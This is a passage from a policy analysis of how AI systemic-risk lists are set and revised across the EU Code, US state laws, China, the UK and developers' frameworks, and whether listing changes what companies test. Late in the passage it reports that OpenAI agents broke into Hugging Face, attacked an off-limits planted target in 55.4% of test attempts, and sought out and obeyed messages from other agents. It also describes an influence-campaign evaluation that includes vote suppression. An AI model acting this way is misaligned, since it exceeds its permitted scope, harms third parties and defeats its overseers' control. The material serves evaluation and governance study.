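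Article 34 expressly covers design and algorithms, so a gap in the law does not explain why the platforms neglected these risks. The argument about incentives predicts this pattern, since changing a recommendation system can cost a platform far more advertising revenue than deleting posts. A more innocent explanation is that platforms already had large teams moderating users' content, and their first reports may have drawn on that existing work. CDT gives the finding a single sentence, in support of its case for stricter AI rules, so it is weak evidence about open-ended duties in general.

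The EU Code offers a more direct test, because its signatories must search for systemic risks beyond the mandatory four. The leading developers' public documents show no clear case of this search adding a risk. Anthropic's legal framework covers exactly the four. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for automated AI research, a risk outside the four. But that risk did not come from the Code's search, because Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI were tracking it before the final Code appeared.

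The full Model Reports go to the AI Office, which may have seen risks that the public has not. Measure 10.2 of the *Code of Practice* requires a published summary to include a high-level description of the assessment results. If a provider identified a fifth risk and published a summary, the risk would therefore probably appear there, but one it had considered and rejected probably would not. Providers may also have searched honestly and found nothing because few risks are specific to the most advanced models in the way the Code requires.

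There is little evidence from Korea yet. The US International Trade Administration reports that the science ministry will generally defer investigations and fines during a grace period of at least one year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life. A working group is reviewing the act, and BSA expects it to consider whether the computing threshold in Article 32 is still appropriate.

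Closed lists also have weaknesses. For example, an event like the Hugging Face break-in could go unreported under California's law.

### What outside evaluators are allowed to question

If companies have reasons not to find new risks, independent evaluators are an obvious safeguard. The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, required providers to obtain outside assessments but limited those assessments to risks the provider had identified. CDT objected that the draft did not require assessors to consider omissions or errors in the provider's selection.

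The final text does not close this gap. In its review *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the consultations, welcomes the end of the draft's division between "selected" and "other" risks. That change affects the provider's own search for risks, but outside evaluators still start only after that search ends, because Appendix 3.5 has them test the model "with regards to the systemic risk", meaning a risk the provider has already identified.

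The task of outside evaluators has also become narrower. The March draft called for outside *assessments* of systemic risk, while the final Code calls for outside *model evaluations*. The Code's glossary defines assessment to include identifying risks and deciding whether they are acceptable, and model evaluation is only one technique used in that process. An outside team could show that a model gives little help with nerve agents, but it would not be assigned to ask why the provider had ignored hospital purchasing.

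A few other provisions come close to filling the gap. Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, although its purpose is to understand a risk already on the provider's list. An evaluator testing cyber offence might notice that several agents copied each other's mistakes, but only by chance.

After release, Measure 3.5 generally gives some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections are strong, but the access is again tied to an identified risk, so a researcher who wanted to study a rejected risk would have no right to access.

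The most promising provision is Measure 8.1, on company management, which requires that the company's board or a similar body receive assurance that the company's risk assessment is adequate. Under the glossary, this includes how the company identified its risks, so an external auditor could object that a risk was missing. However, the Code calls for external assurance only "as appropriate", and the auditor would report to the company's board rather than the AI Office.

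ALLAI also criticises the exceptions that let a provider do without outside evaluators. One exception covers models "similarly safe" to an earlier one. ALLAI argues that similar models can pose different risks depending on how, where and by whom they are used. The antibiotic shortage supports this, because the danger depends on how many hospitals rely on the same agents, which a benchmark score would not reveal. A provider cannot use the exception if it foresees a materially different scenario, but the provider makes that judgement itself.

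The DSA gives outsiders a wider task. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks every year whether a platform has complied with its duties, including those in Article 34, and so has to consider whether the platform identified its risks properly. The platform pays for the audit, which may discourage harsh findings.

### Requiring reasons for exclusions

The remedy that takes the least extra work would be to make providers explain why they left a risk out. The Code already requires them to describe in the Model Report how they searched for risks and to keep track of key decisions, so much of the material should exist. The AI Office could ask each provider to go through the dozen or so examples in Appendix 1.1 and state which condition each rejected risk fails and on what evidence. METR's example framework already includes a commitment to publish such reasons.

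In the hospital case, a provider might write that it had considered risks to public health from agents that all react in the same way, and rejected them because fewer than 20 hospitals used the model for purchasing. An official could check that figure. If the number later rose to 2,000, the provider could no longer rely on that reason. A written reason would also make enforcement easier, because the AI Office could challenge a stated judgement instead of proving what the company should have foreseen.

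Providers could paste the same boilerplate into every report. They also can't give reasons for rejecting a risk they never thought of. Outside evaluators could help with both problems if their contracts included a review of the exclusions and enough time to test one or two risks that the provider had rejected. A provider might fairly object that evaluators with no list could demand tests for anything, but a fixed limit on the number of extra tests would answer that.

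Publishing the reasons would let other researchers challenge them. The Code's second draft encouraged providers to publish their frameworks and Model Reports with sensitive details removed, but, as CDT observed, the third draft made non-disclosure the default. The final text still requires publication only where it is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A provider could publish its reason for rejecting the hospital scenario without helping an attacker, although its reasons for rejecting a particular weapons scenario might need to stay confidential.

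States with closed lists could adopt a more modest open-ended duty. California could require developers to disclose any other severe risk they had found, whether or not it met the definition of catastrophic risk. Prosecutors would then need to show only what the company knew, which internal emails and test results can establish, and not what it should have foreseen. But this duty would give companies a reason not to look for risks, unless legislators also required a minimum search.

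## How a risk domain is added or removed

California would need a new act to impose such a duty, because its definition of catastrophic risk is written into statute. Other lists of risks are much easier to change. The British technology secretary can redirect the AI Security Institute with a letter, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 by publishing a new version of its policy. The EU Code falls in between, since the AI Office can start a revision at any time but needs companies to sign the revised code.

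The table shows how each list can change, as of December 2026. It includes the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, such as AI that ranks job applicants. That list is separate from the Code's, but the Act has a far more detailed procedure for changing it.

| List | Who can propose a change | Who decides | Criteria | Likely time | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code's four specified risks | Anyone informally; the AI Office organises the review | The Commission and the AI Board assess the text, then each company decides whether to sign | The Act's definition of systemic risk | Review at least every two years; the first drafting took nine months | Possible, but without a procedure of its own |
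| AI Act's high-risk uses (Article 7) | The Commission | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Eleven factors in the Act | Preparation, then three to six months for objections | Yes, under two conditions |
| California's catastrophic risks | Any legislator | Legislature and governor | None | Under nine months for SB 53 | Only by a new act |
| New York's catastrophic risks | Any legislator; a state office can recommend changes from 2028 | Legislature and governor | None | Under three months for the 2026 amendment | Only by a new act |
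| China's content standard | TC260 and other bodies | The two national standards authorities | None specific to AI risks | About 21 months for the current standard | By revising or abolishing the standard |
| UK AI Security Institute's mandate | Ministers, staff or outsiders | The technology secretary | None in law | Days or weeks | By the same decision |
| Developers' own policies | Company staff | Company leadership | The company's own | Whenever the company chooses | Yes, though some laws require a published reason |

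The quickest changes generally require the least from developers. A minister's letter directs only the institute's staff, while an act of the California legislature takes most of a year but carries penalties.

### Reviewing the EU Code

Under Article 56(8) of the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code "as appropriate", but the article sets no timetable. In their statement on the final *Code of Practice*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter suggested reviews at regular intervals, such as every two years, so that companies could plan for them. Independent experts and other interested groups would contribute, but the reviews could be less thorough than the original drafting.

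The chairs also asked for emergency updates that could take effect immediately, though only in "very rare and exceptional cases". Between updates, the AI Office would issue guidance on new developments. The chairs worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development, and proposed a foresight unit to do it.

The European Commission has adopted the two-year timetable. According to its *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least that often, so the first review is due by July 2027. The Office may propose updates because of new technology, changes in the risks or experience with the rules, and it may also propose a streamlined process for making them. A second Commission page, last revised on 20 July 2026, gives the same schedule. Neither page provides for emergency updates.

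Such updates would be hard to fit into a voluntary code. The Commission plans to invite signatories to sign each new text, and signatories can withdraw at any time. An update could therefore take effect immediately only if companies had agreed to this in advance. The FAQ does not explain what happens to a company that has signed the old text but refuses the new one.

The European Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to explain how they comply with the Act, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. These companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Adding a fifth mandatory risk to the Code would therefore affect Meta, which has not signed, by giving it one more difference to explain.

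### Other routes in the EU

The AI Office can issue guidance without reopening the text. Signatories have agreed to read the safety chapter together with that guidance, so the office could broaden what an existing entry covers in practice. For instance, it could explain that a provider should consider groups of cooperating models when it assesses loss of control. But guidance that created a new mandatory risk would go beyond interpretation, and a signatory could reasonably challenge it.

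Under Article 90 of the Act, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The office may then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if the evaluation confirms a serious concern, require the provider to reduce the risk. An alert can therefore lead to tests of one model for a risk that is not on any list, but it does not change the Code. Several alerts about the same risk would make a good case for revising the Code. Panel members can also raise a subject less formally, since the European Commission invited them in November 2026 to suggest topics for future work.

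Article 56, as adopted in 2024, allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out how to apply a law. Approval would give the code "general validity" in the EU, though it was unclear what that would mean for companies that had not signed. In August 2025 the Commission concluded that the Code was adequate and left it open to later adaptation, as Digital Policy Alert records. It did not adopt an implementing act as part of that assessment, and the Code remains voluntary.

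The Commission may no longer have the power to give the Code general validity. A summary by the legislative alert service BILL lists the removal of that power among the changes in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, but the final law may not have kept that change. The 2024 text also let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code existed. It has no grounds to do so while it considers the Code adequate, but it might if it decided that the Code had become inadequate, perhaps because the Code omitted a serious new risk.

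European standards bodies could also write a harmonised standard with a different list. Companies that followed it would gain the formal presumption of conformity that the Code cannot offer, so many would probably prefer it. This route is slow. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline.

Finally, the EU can amend the Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It was meant to simplify the rules, but legislators also used it to add two practices to the Act's list of prohibited uses, as the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains. They could add a mandatory risk to Article 55 in the same way. The Omnibus took eight months, which is quick for an EU law, and an amendment could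 easily take longer if legislators disagreed over which risks to name.

### The more detailed rules for high-risk uses

The AI Act groups high-risk uses into eight areas, including employment and education. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use within one of these areas if it is at least as dangerous as those already listed. The Commission must consider eleven factors, including whether the use has already caused harm, how dependent people are on the system's decision and how easily they can reverse its effects.

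The Commission can also remove a use, but only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection in the EU. Additions and removals take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either institution can extend that period by another three months. Adding a whole new area requires legislation.

One of Article 7's eleven factors is how well other EU laws already deal with the harm. The Code's drafters relied on a similar argument when they took discrimination off the mandatory list. Article 7 provides a legal basis for this argument that Article 55 lacks. A procedure like Article 7's for systemic risks would also have required the drafters to show that the removal would not reduce protection.

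### What state officials can change

Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, from 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine who has to comply, as the text in AGORA shows. The department must consider factors such as international standards and whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply to it. The act does not require a similar review of "catastrophic risk", the term that covers which kinds of harm and conduct count.

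California's Office of Emergency Services can write regulations, but only to accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's. From 2027 it will publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents. That summary will be poor evidence for extending the definition, because it will leave out most events that the act does not already cover, such as a stolen election or a slow fraud.

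New York's new office has wider powers. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, authorises the office to adopt rules that implement the act and to consider further reporting or publication requirements. These rules cannot change the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, but they might affect what it covers, because the act does not define "single incident". If the office decided that two million related phone frauds were one incident, the $1.2 billion scheme described earlier could count as a catastrophic risk in New York, unless a court disagreed.

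From January 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report that includes any updates it recommends to the act. These recommendations can address any part of the act, so the office could propose adding manipulation as a risk or removing an existing one. The report can also include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it is not limited to incidents that fit the current definition.

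The legislature would still have to act on the recommendation, which it can do quickly when the main parties agree. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026 and that the governor signed it on 27 March. But the governor had negotiated the changes with lawmakers beforehand, and a contested new risk would probably take longer. A change in one state would also not change the definitions in the other two.

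### Standards in China and ministers in Britain

TC260 prepares changes to China's content standard, and the two national standards authorities approve them. China's general rules allow about 18 months for drafting a recommended standard and call for a review within five years, after which the authorities can keep, revise or abolish it. The current test took effect as a national standard about 21 months after TC260's first version of February 2024. A revision can remove material without much notice, as when TC260 dropped its only sentence on frontier risks.

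The Cyberspace Administration of China can issue binding measures without waiting for a standard. TC260's Governance Framework is even easier to update, and has had a new version every September since 2024, but it is only guidance.

In Britain, no act of Parliament lists the AI Security Institute's risk domains. The technology secretary can change them without consulting anyone or meeting any criteria, as Peter Kyle did when he removed bias in February 2025. A successor could restore it just as quickly. The US commerce secretary has similar freedom over CAISI's priorities, within the limits of any law or presidential order.

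### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google DeepMind adds manipulation

OpenAI has the clearest published criteria of any developer. Under its Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025, a capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates is:

- plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify how the capability would cause severe harm;
- measurable with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm;
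- severe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm with the tools available in 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that the harm comes at once or nobody can put it right.

When OpenAI introduced these criteria, it removed persuasion, which its first framework had tracked. It said it would deal with the risk in other ways, including its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI removed the category even though it had rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion, the second-lowest of four levels.

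The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because if a chatbot changes people's opinions slowly, journalists and opponents have time to notice and respond. It is easier to meet just before an election, because a false story that spreads in the final two days can change the result, and governments seldom rerun a national vote.

Google DeepMind made the opposite decision five months later. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published on 22 September 2025, added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. The company said this built on its own research into how AI systems manipulate people. It had also agreed to sign the EU Code a few weeks earlier, so the legal requirement may have influenced the decision.

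Neither company needed permission. Developers have since come under some duties to explain such changes. California requires them to justify material changes publicly, and signatories of the Code must record how and why they changed their frameworks and give the AI Office the full text within five business days of approving it. These rules make it harder to remove a risk quietly, but a company can still drop any risk that the law does not require it to cover.

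### Adding automated AI research to every list

Automated AI research could outpace a company's safety work. Several developers already track this risk, but neither the Code nor the state laws list it separately, so it is a useful test case for these procedures.

Uuk reports that on 16 November 2026 the EU's AI Office presented its review of technological developments, including the automation of AI research, to the Advisory Forum, which represents outside interests. A member of the Scientific Panel could propose the automation of AI research as a topic, and the AI Office could review the Code earlier than planned. The drafters would then have to name a harm, because they decided in 2024 that a capability is not a risk in itself. They could refer to "risks from AI development that outpaces a provider's ability to assess and control new models".

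That entry would easily meet the condition that a risk must be specific to the most advanced models. It might not meet the condition that the impact can spread across the value chain, because a company could keep its research model to itself. The drafters could answer that models built with the research model's help will reach customers.

If a review began in January 2027 and took as long as the original drafting, a new text could be ready that autumn. The Commission and the AI Board would then assess it, and the companies would decide whether to sign. Most of the leading signatories already track the risk, so they would have less reason than usual to object, but xAI would have more new work.

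In the meantime, the AI Office could issue guidance that providers should examine automated research when they assess the risk of loss of control. It could also send providers evidence that this research is outpacing safety work, and they would have to consider that evidence when listing possible systemic risks. Either step might take only a few months. But a provider could still conclude that its researchers direct their models reliably and that the risk is not systemic.

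California's legislature could add automated research as a fourth kind of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. This would accomplish little, because the harm thresholds and the single-incident condition would still apply, and the harm from research usually comes later, through the model it produces. A more effective bill would require each company to describe how it manages automated research, whether or not anyone can link that research to a particular disaster. If it moved as quickly as SB 53 did, a bill introduced in January 2027 could become law that September. New York and Illinois would have to pass their own versions.

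New York's office could act sooner. Once the act takes effect in January 2027, it could propose a rule requiring large developers to publish how much of their research is done by AI and how they check that work. Companies might object that the rule went beyond the act's purpose, but the office has fairly broad power to require more information for the sake of safety and transparency. The rule would not make automated research a catastrophic risk under the act.

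China's content standard is a poor place to add this risk because it does not cover internal models. The planned standard on grading AI risks is a better option. TC260 could use it to place systems that can improve other AI systems in the highest risk levels and specify a test for them, though regulators would still have to make that test compulsory.

A British minister could add the domain within days. The institute could then study how well models perform research tasks, which it can do from outside a company. Finding out whether a company's research is outpacing its safety work would require access to internal models and records, which the company could refuse. Britain would need legislation to make the assessment mandatory.

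Meta and xAI could add automated research to their frameworks as a risk domain as soon as their leaders agreed. They could borrow a definition and a threshold from their competitors or from METR's example framework, so lacking a method would be a weak reason to wait.

### Why removal is rarer

Formal removals from binding lists are rare, but the lists are too new for this to mean much. The Code has listed the same four risks since July 2025, and California has removed none from its definition since September 2025. Most removals happened while a text was still being negotiated, as with discrimination in the Code, or were made by a party that could decide alone, such as a minister or a company.

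Evidence for adding a risk domain is easier to find than evidence for removing one. A single serious incident can show that a danger is real, but ten years without one do not show that the danger has gone, because the tests and safeguards may have prevented incidents. A developer that stopped testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons would also lose the results that could show that stopping was a mistake.

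Officials also risk more blame for removing an entry than for keeping an unnecessary one. If the AI Office dropped radiological weapons from the Code and someone then used a model to build one, people would blame the office. If it kept an unnecessary entry, a few companies would each waste several weeks of specialists' time, and hardly anyone else would notice. The experts an official would consult may also want to keep the entry. FAR.AI's consortium, for example, has a three-year contract to work on CBRN for the EU. That gives it little reason to recommend removing its own subject, though its advice may still be right.

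Testing for an outdated risk may also take too little work to justify a dispute over removing it. Under the Code, a risk that had become less serious might need only a short check. Removal would save more work under China's standard, which sets a minimum number of questions for every risk on the list.

### Expiry dates and fixed reviews

If mandatory risks had an expiry date, they would leave the list by default instead of staying on it. Each could lapse after three years, for instance, unless the AI Office renewed it and published its reasons. No official would have to take the blame for a removal, and specialists could move from an old danger to a newer one. Companies could also learn from the published reasons what evidence might justify dropping the risk next time.

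The drawback is that a useful entry can expire by accident. A 2015 US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks had support from both parties, yet it lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown in autumn 2025. Testing for a risk of mass death should not depend on whether legislators pass a budget. Companies might also put off hiring virologists if they expected the biological entry to lapse within a year.

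A fixed review avoids this because the entry stays in force while officials examine it. It also gives companies the predictability that the Code's chairs wanted and critics a date by which to submit evidence. But officials can keep the whole list every time without serious thought. They would find this harder if they had to publish a reason for each entry they kept and each proposed entry they rejected.

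Two years is also a long time in this field. Part of the Safety Report's 2026 assessment of loss of control was out of date within months. Loss of control was already on the EU's list, but if an unlisted danger emerged as quickly, the next review could be more than a year away. This is the best argument for the emergency updates that the chairs proposed.

Expiry dates would suit emergency additions better than the permanent list. For example, the AI Office could add automated AI research at short notice, on incomplete evidence, and the entry would lapse at the next scheduled review unless the drafters found good reason to keep it. Companies might agree in advance to accept such temporary entries, since a mistaken one would mean at most two years of extra tests.

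## Whether listing a domain changes what is tested

People who dispute which risks belong on an official list assume that listing matters. Supporters of lists expect listed domains to attract tests, money and staff, and expect companies to neglect unlisted ones. The EU's tender only partly fits this expectation, because it funded work on bias as well as on the four mandatory risks.

The rival view is that officials list the risks that developers and testing institutes already know how to test. Hugging Face suspected this when it read the Code's first draft. The dates support this view for most of the list, since OpenAI was already tracking similar risks in December 2023, 19 months before the final Code.

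If listing a risk leads companies to test for it, a company that had no test for that risk would likely introduce one soon after the listing. If lists instead follow existing testing, the tests would likely predate the listing and change little after it.

### Public benchmarks when the Code appeared

In August 2025, a month after the final Code was published, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues compared the Code with the benchmarks then in common use (*Bench-2-CoP*, 2025). They reviewed the public documents of five leading developers and chose five benchmarks that these companies reported. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer test would do better. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

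For a sample of 597 questions, experts marked which of 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the Code each question tested. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and the model that agreed best with the experts was used to label the full set. Its agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
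|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research | 0 |

Bias had over a thousand times as many questions as weapons and hacking combined, but the Code leaves bias optional. The drafters therefore did not take their mandatory list from popular benchmarks.

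They could still have taken it from developers' more specialised tests, which this study mostly leaves out. Prandi and colleagues' review shows that OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting biology tests from SecureBio, which are not among the six benchmarks. The study also excludes confidential evaluations by outside groups such as METR. More than half of the questions come from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and the researchers often treated wrong answers to its factual questions as hallucinations. The zeros in the last row therefore show a gap only in six widely used benchmarks.

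Only the 642 questions in the table, about a third of one percent of the total, test harmful manipulation directly. Prandi and colleagues report 88.2% coverage for this risk because they added up the questions on hallucination, bias and three other categories that could contribute to manipulation. That figure makes harmful manipulation look like the best-tested of the four mandatory risks.

A year later, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public index around the Code's four risks. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items selected from 19 public benchmarks. They used the MIT repository to match each benchmark to a harm, then matched the harms to the four risks. The index grades each company on each of the four risks, but not on discrimination.

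The Code has influenced which results the public can easily compare. The index does not show that the Code led anyone to write a new benchmark, because the researchers sorted existing ones under the Code's headings. Comparing the index with *Bench-2-CoP* also does not show how testing changed over time, because Prandi and colleagues chose mostly popular benchmarks, whereas Emmerson and colleagues chose those they thought gave the clearest evidence about the four risks.

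The index suggests why manipulation has lagged behind. To stop models from relying on memorised answers, the researchers reworded the items and placed them in new scenarios. A human rater judged that 92% of the sampled cyber items still tested the same harm afterwards, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. Seven of the nine companies scored worst on manipulation, but those scores may partly reflect flaws in the reworded items rather than the models' behaviour.

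Benchmark designers also tend to test familiar risks, whether or not an official list exists. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 81% test only known risks defined in advance.

### Which risks governance documents discuss

Other researchers have counted how often laws and policies mention each risk. In the largest project, the MIT team and CSET mapped over 1,000 documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that each document gets 1 to 3 points for each of MIT's 24 subdomains, and that good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description.

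Language models score the documents. CSET describes a pilot in which the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, a small check for such a large collection. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the models tend to score documents as covering more than they do. Most of the documents are US federal texts, so the map provides little information about the EU or China.

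A forum post, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, interprets a similar exercise as support for the rival view. Alignment and control got the highest average score of any risk category, 1.04, which is barely above the level for a mere mention. The post argues that people who write governance documents favour risks they can address with existing tools, such as red-teaming and safety evaluations, and that lost jobs get less attention because addressing them would require action by labour ministries and schools.

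This is a plausible explanation, but the scores alone can't confirm it. Lawmakers might discuss control of AI because companies test for it, or companies might test for it because lawmakers keep asking. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare the date of each legal text with the dates of the tests.

### One developer before and after the Code

System cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's tests and safeguards, allow a rough comparison over time. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, two months before the final Code, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. In the table, "yes" means the card reports tests devoted to the domain.

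| Domain | May 2025 | September 2026 | Status in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes, mainly biological | Yes | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Part of loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | Mandatory |
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes | Candidate |
| Child safety | Yes | Yes | Candidate, for sexual abuse material |
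| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | No | Yes | Candidate, under public mental health |

The number of domains tested rises from six to eight. Most of the mandatory domains were already being tested before the Code was final, as the rival view predicts. Only one of the two added domains is mandatory, so a legal requirement can't be the only reason for adding tests.

A mandatory entry also does not guarantee a published test. The Code's CBRN entry includes radiological and nuclear weapons, but the weapons tests in the September 2026 card are all chemical or biological. Anthropic may have covered the other two in its confidential report to the AI Office.

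A different grouping of domains would change the count, and a "yes" can mean one benchmark or months of work. The cards also contain only what Anthropic chose to publish, and outsiders can't easily repeat some of the tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that some headline results depend on internal test frameworks and proprietary methods, a practice it describes as common across the industry.

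The models also changed between the two dates. An agent that can run a whole influence campaign needs tests that would have made little sense for a weaker chatbot. A better study would compare a company that has signed the Code with a similar one that has not, such as Meta, over the same months.

Incidents can also prompt new tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that the company developed after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The testers gave models very hard hacking problems and planted a second target, which the models were not supposed to attack, in the test's own infrastructure. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the second target in 55.4% of attempts at maximum effort, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The break-in prompted this test, although loss of control had already been on the EU's mandatory list for about a year.

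OpenAI is also developing tests of whether agents seek out and obey messages from other agents, because it saw this behaviour in the same incident. *Bench-2-CoP* found no questions about collusion between AI systems.

### Manipulation at Anthropic and OpenAI

Harmful manipulation is the best example supporting the view that listing a risk leads to tests for it. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the evaluation, Anthropic introduced its test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. The model had to run an influence campaign from start to finish on a simulated social media platform, against moderators and opponents. In one scenario, it had to suppress votes with a fake grassroots movement. Anthropic used a version of the model with less safety training to measure what it could do rather than what it would refuse.

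Several details suggest that Anthropic ran the test because of the Code. Its legal framework did not cover manipulation in December 2025, but did by July 2026. The summary describes the test as measuring help with influence "through persuasion, deception, or personalized targeting", which is almost exactly the Code's wording. Anthropic also compares the result with a "Tier 2" manipulation threshold, and the Code requires measurable tiers. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no entry for manipulation, so a test done only for internal reasons would have had no threshold to compare against.

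Anthropic might have built the test anyway, since its agents were improving and the US midterm elections were approaching. But those reasons would not explain the legal wording or the tiers.

Anthropic has not yet learned much from the test. In September 2026 the version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the Tier 2 range, and Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. The test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and its targets were simulated people. The mandatory listing led Anthropic to start measuring manipulation but did not provide a good method for doing so.

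Researchers are developing better methods, partly with the law in mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares a model instructed to manipulate someone with the same model without that instruction, and with a control condition. This separates what the model can do from what it tends to do. The paper notes that the Code defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The paper's method also examines the process, such as whether the model uses manipulative tactics, because testers can observe that reliably before release. If such tactics predict harm, companies could use them as an early warning.

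OpenAI's history gives less support to the idea that the EU list changes what is tested. The company was studying persuasion long before the Code, and the outside testers for GPT-4o included people with expertise in it. But OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion three months before the EU made manipulation a mandatory domain, and in May 2026 its public document still set no tiers for it.

The AI Office could not yet impose fines, so OpenAI risked little by moving slowly. OpenAI's earlier work also helps explain how manipulation got onto the EU's list, so the rival view may be right about the entry's origin, even though the entry later led Anthropic to add a test.

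### Discrimination without a mandatory entry

Some testing for discrimination has continued since the Code's drafters made that risk optional in March 2025, so companies do not neglect every risk without a mandatory entry. BBQ is a public benchmark that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves the answer unclear. It is older than the Code and accounts for 96% of the bias questions in *Bench-2-CoP*. Anthropic used it in May 2025 and again in September 2026, when it also tested for political bias.

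BBQ remains in use without legal support partly because its questions are free, software can grade the answers, and nobody needs a security clearance to run it. Its popularity also has a drawback, because the industry's understanding of bias now depends heavily on one benchmark, which covers nine protected characteristics and reflects mainly Western ideas of discrimination.

The amount of detail companies publish about bias has varied a great deal. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outside researchers. The scale ran from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed account. Across seven social impacts, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

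The table shows the average bias score in developers' reports, next to the status of discrimination in the Code at the time.

| Quarter | Models | Average bias score | Status of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | 15 | 0.87 | No draft yet |
| July to September 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | No draft yet |
| October to December 2024 | 19 | 0.42 | Mandatory in the first two drafts |
| January to March 2025 | 14 | 0.57 | Mandatory, then optional from 11 March |
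| April to June 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | Optional |
| July to September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | Candidate in the final text |

The steepest fall came before any draft existed, and the highest score came after discrimination had left the mandatory list. The dip in spring 2025 fits the idea that companies lost interest once the risk became optional, but the rebound that summer does not. The drafts were not binding in any case, and because each quarter covers different models from different companies, much of the movement may be chance.

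The researchers' ten interviews with developers' representatives give better evidence about motives. One company representative said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay." Companies paid more attention to toxic content, and several interviewees linked this to the risk of embarrassment. These interviews suggest that a legal list is one of several pressures on companies, and that it matters most for risks that threaten neither sales nor reputation.

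Published reports can also leave out tests that companies ran. China's content standard calls for companies to test a public chatbot with questions on discrimination before filing it with officials, but Reuel and colleagues gave Z.ai's release reports an average score of only 0.29 for bias. Z.ai may well have tested its chatbot and sent the results only to officials.

Discrimination therefore counts against the claim that unlisted domains go untested. It only partly supports the rival view, because the Code does not make the domain mandatory despite years of established tests. Without a mandatory place, discrimination results have no set consequence. Anthropic has a tier against which to measure its manipulation score, but none for its BBQ score.
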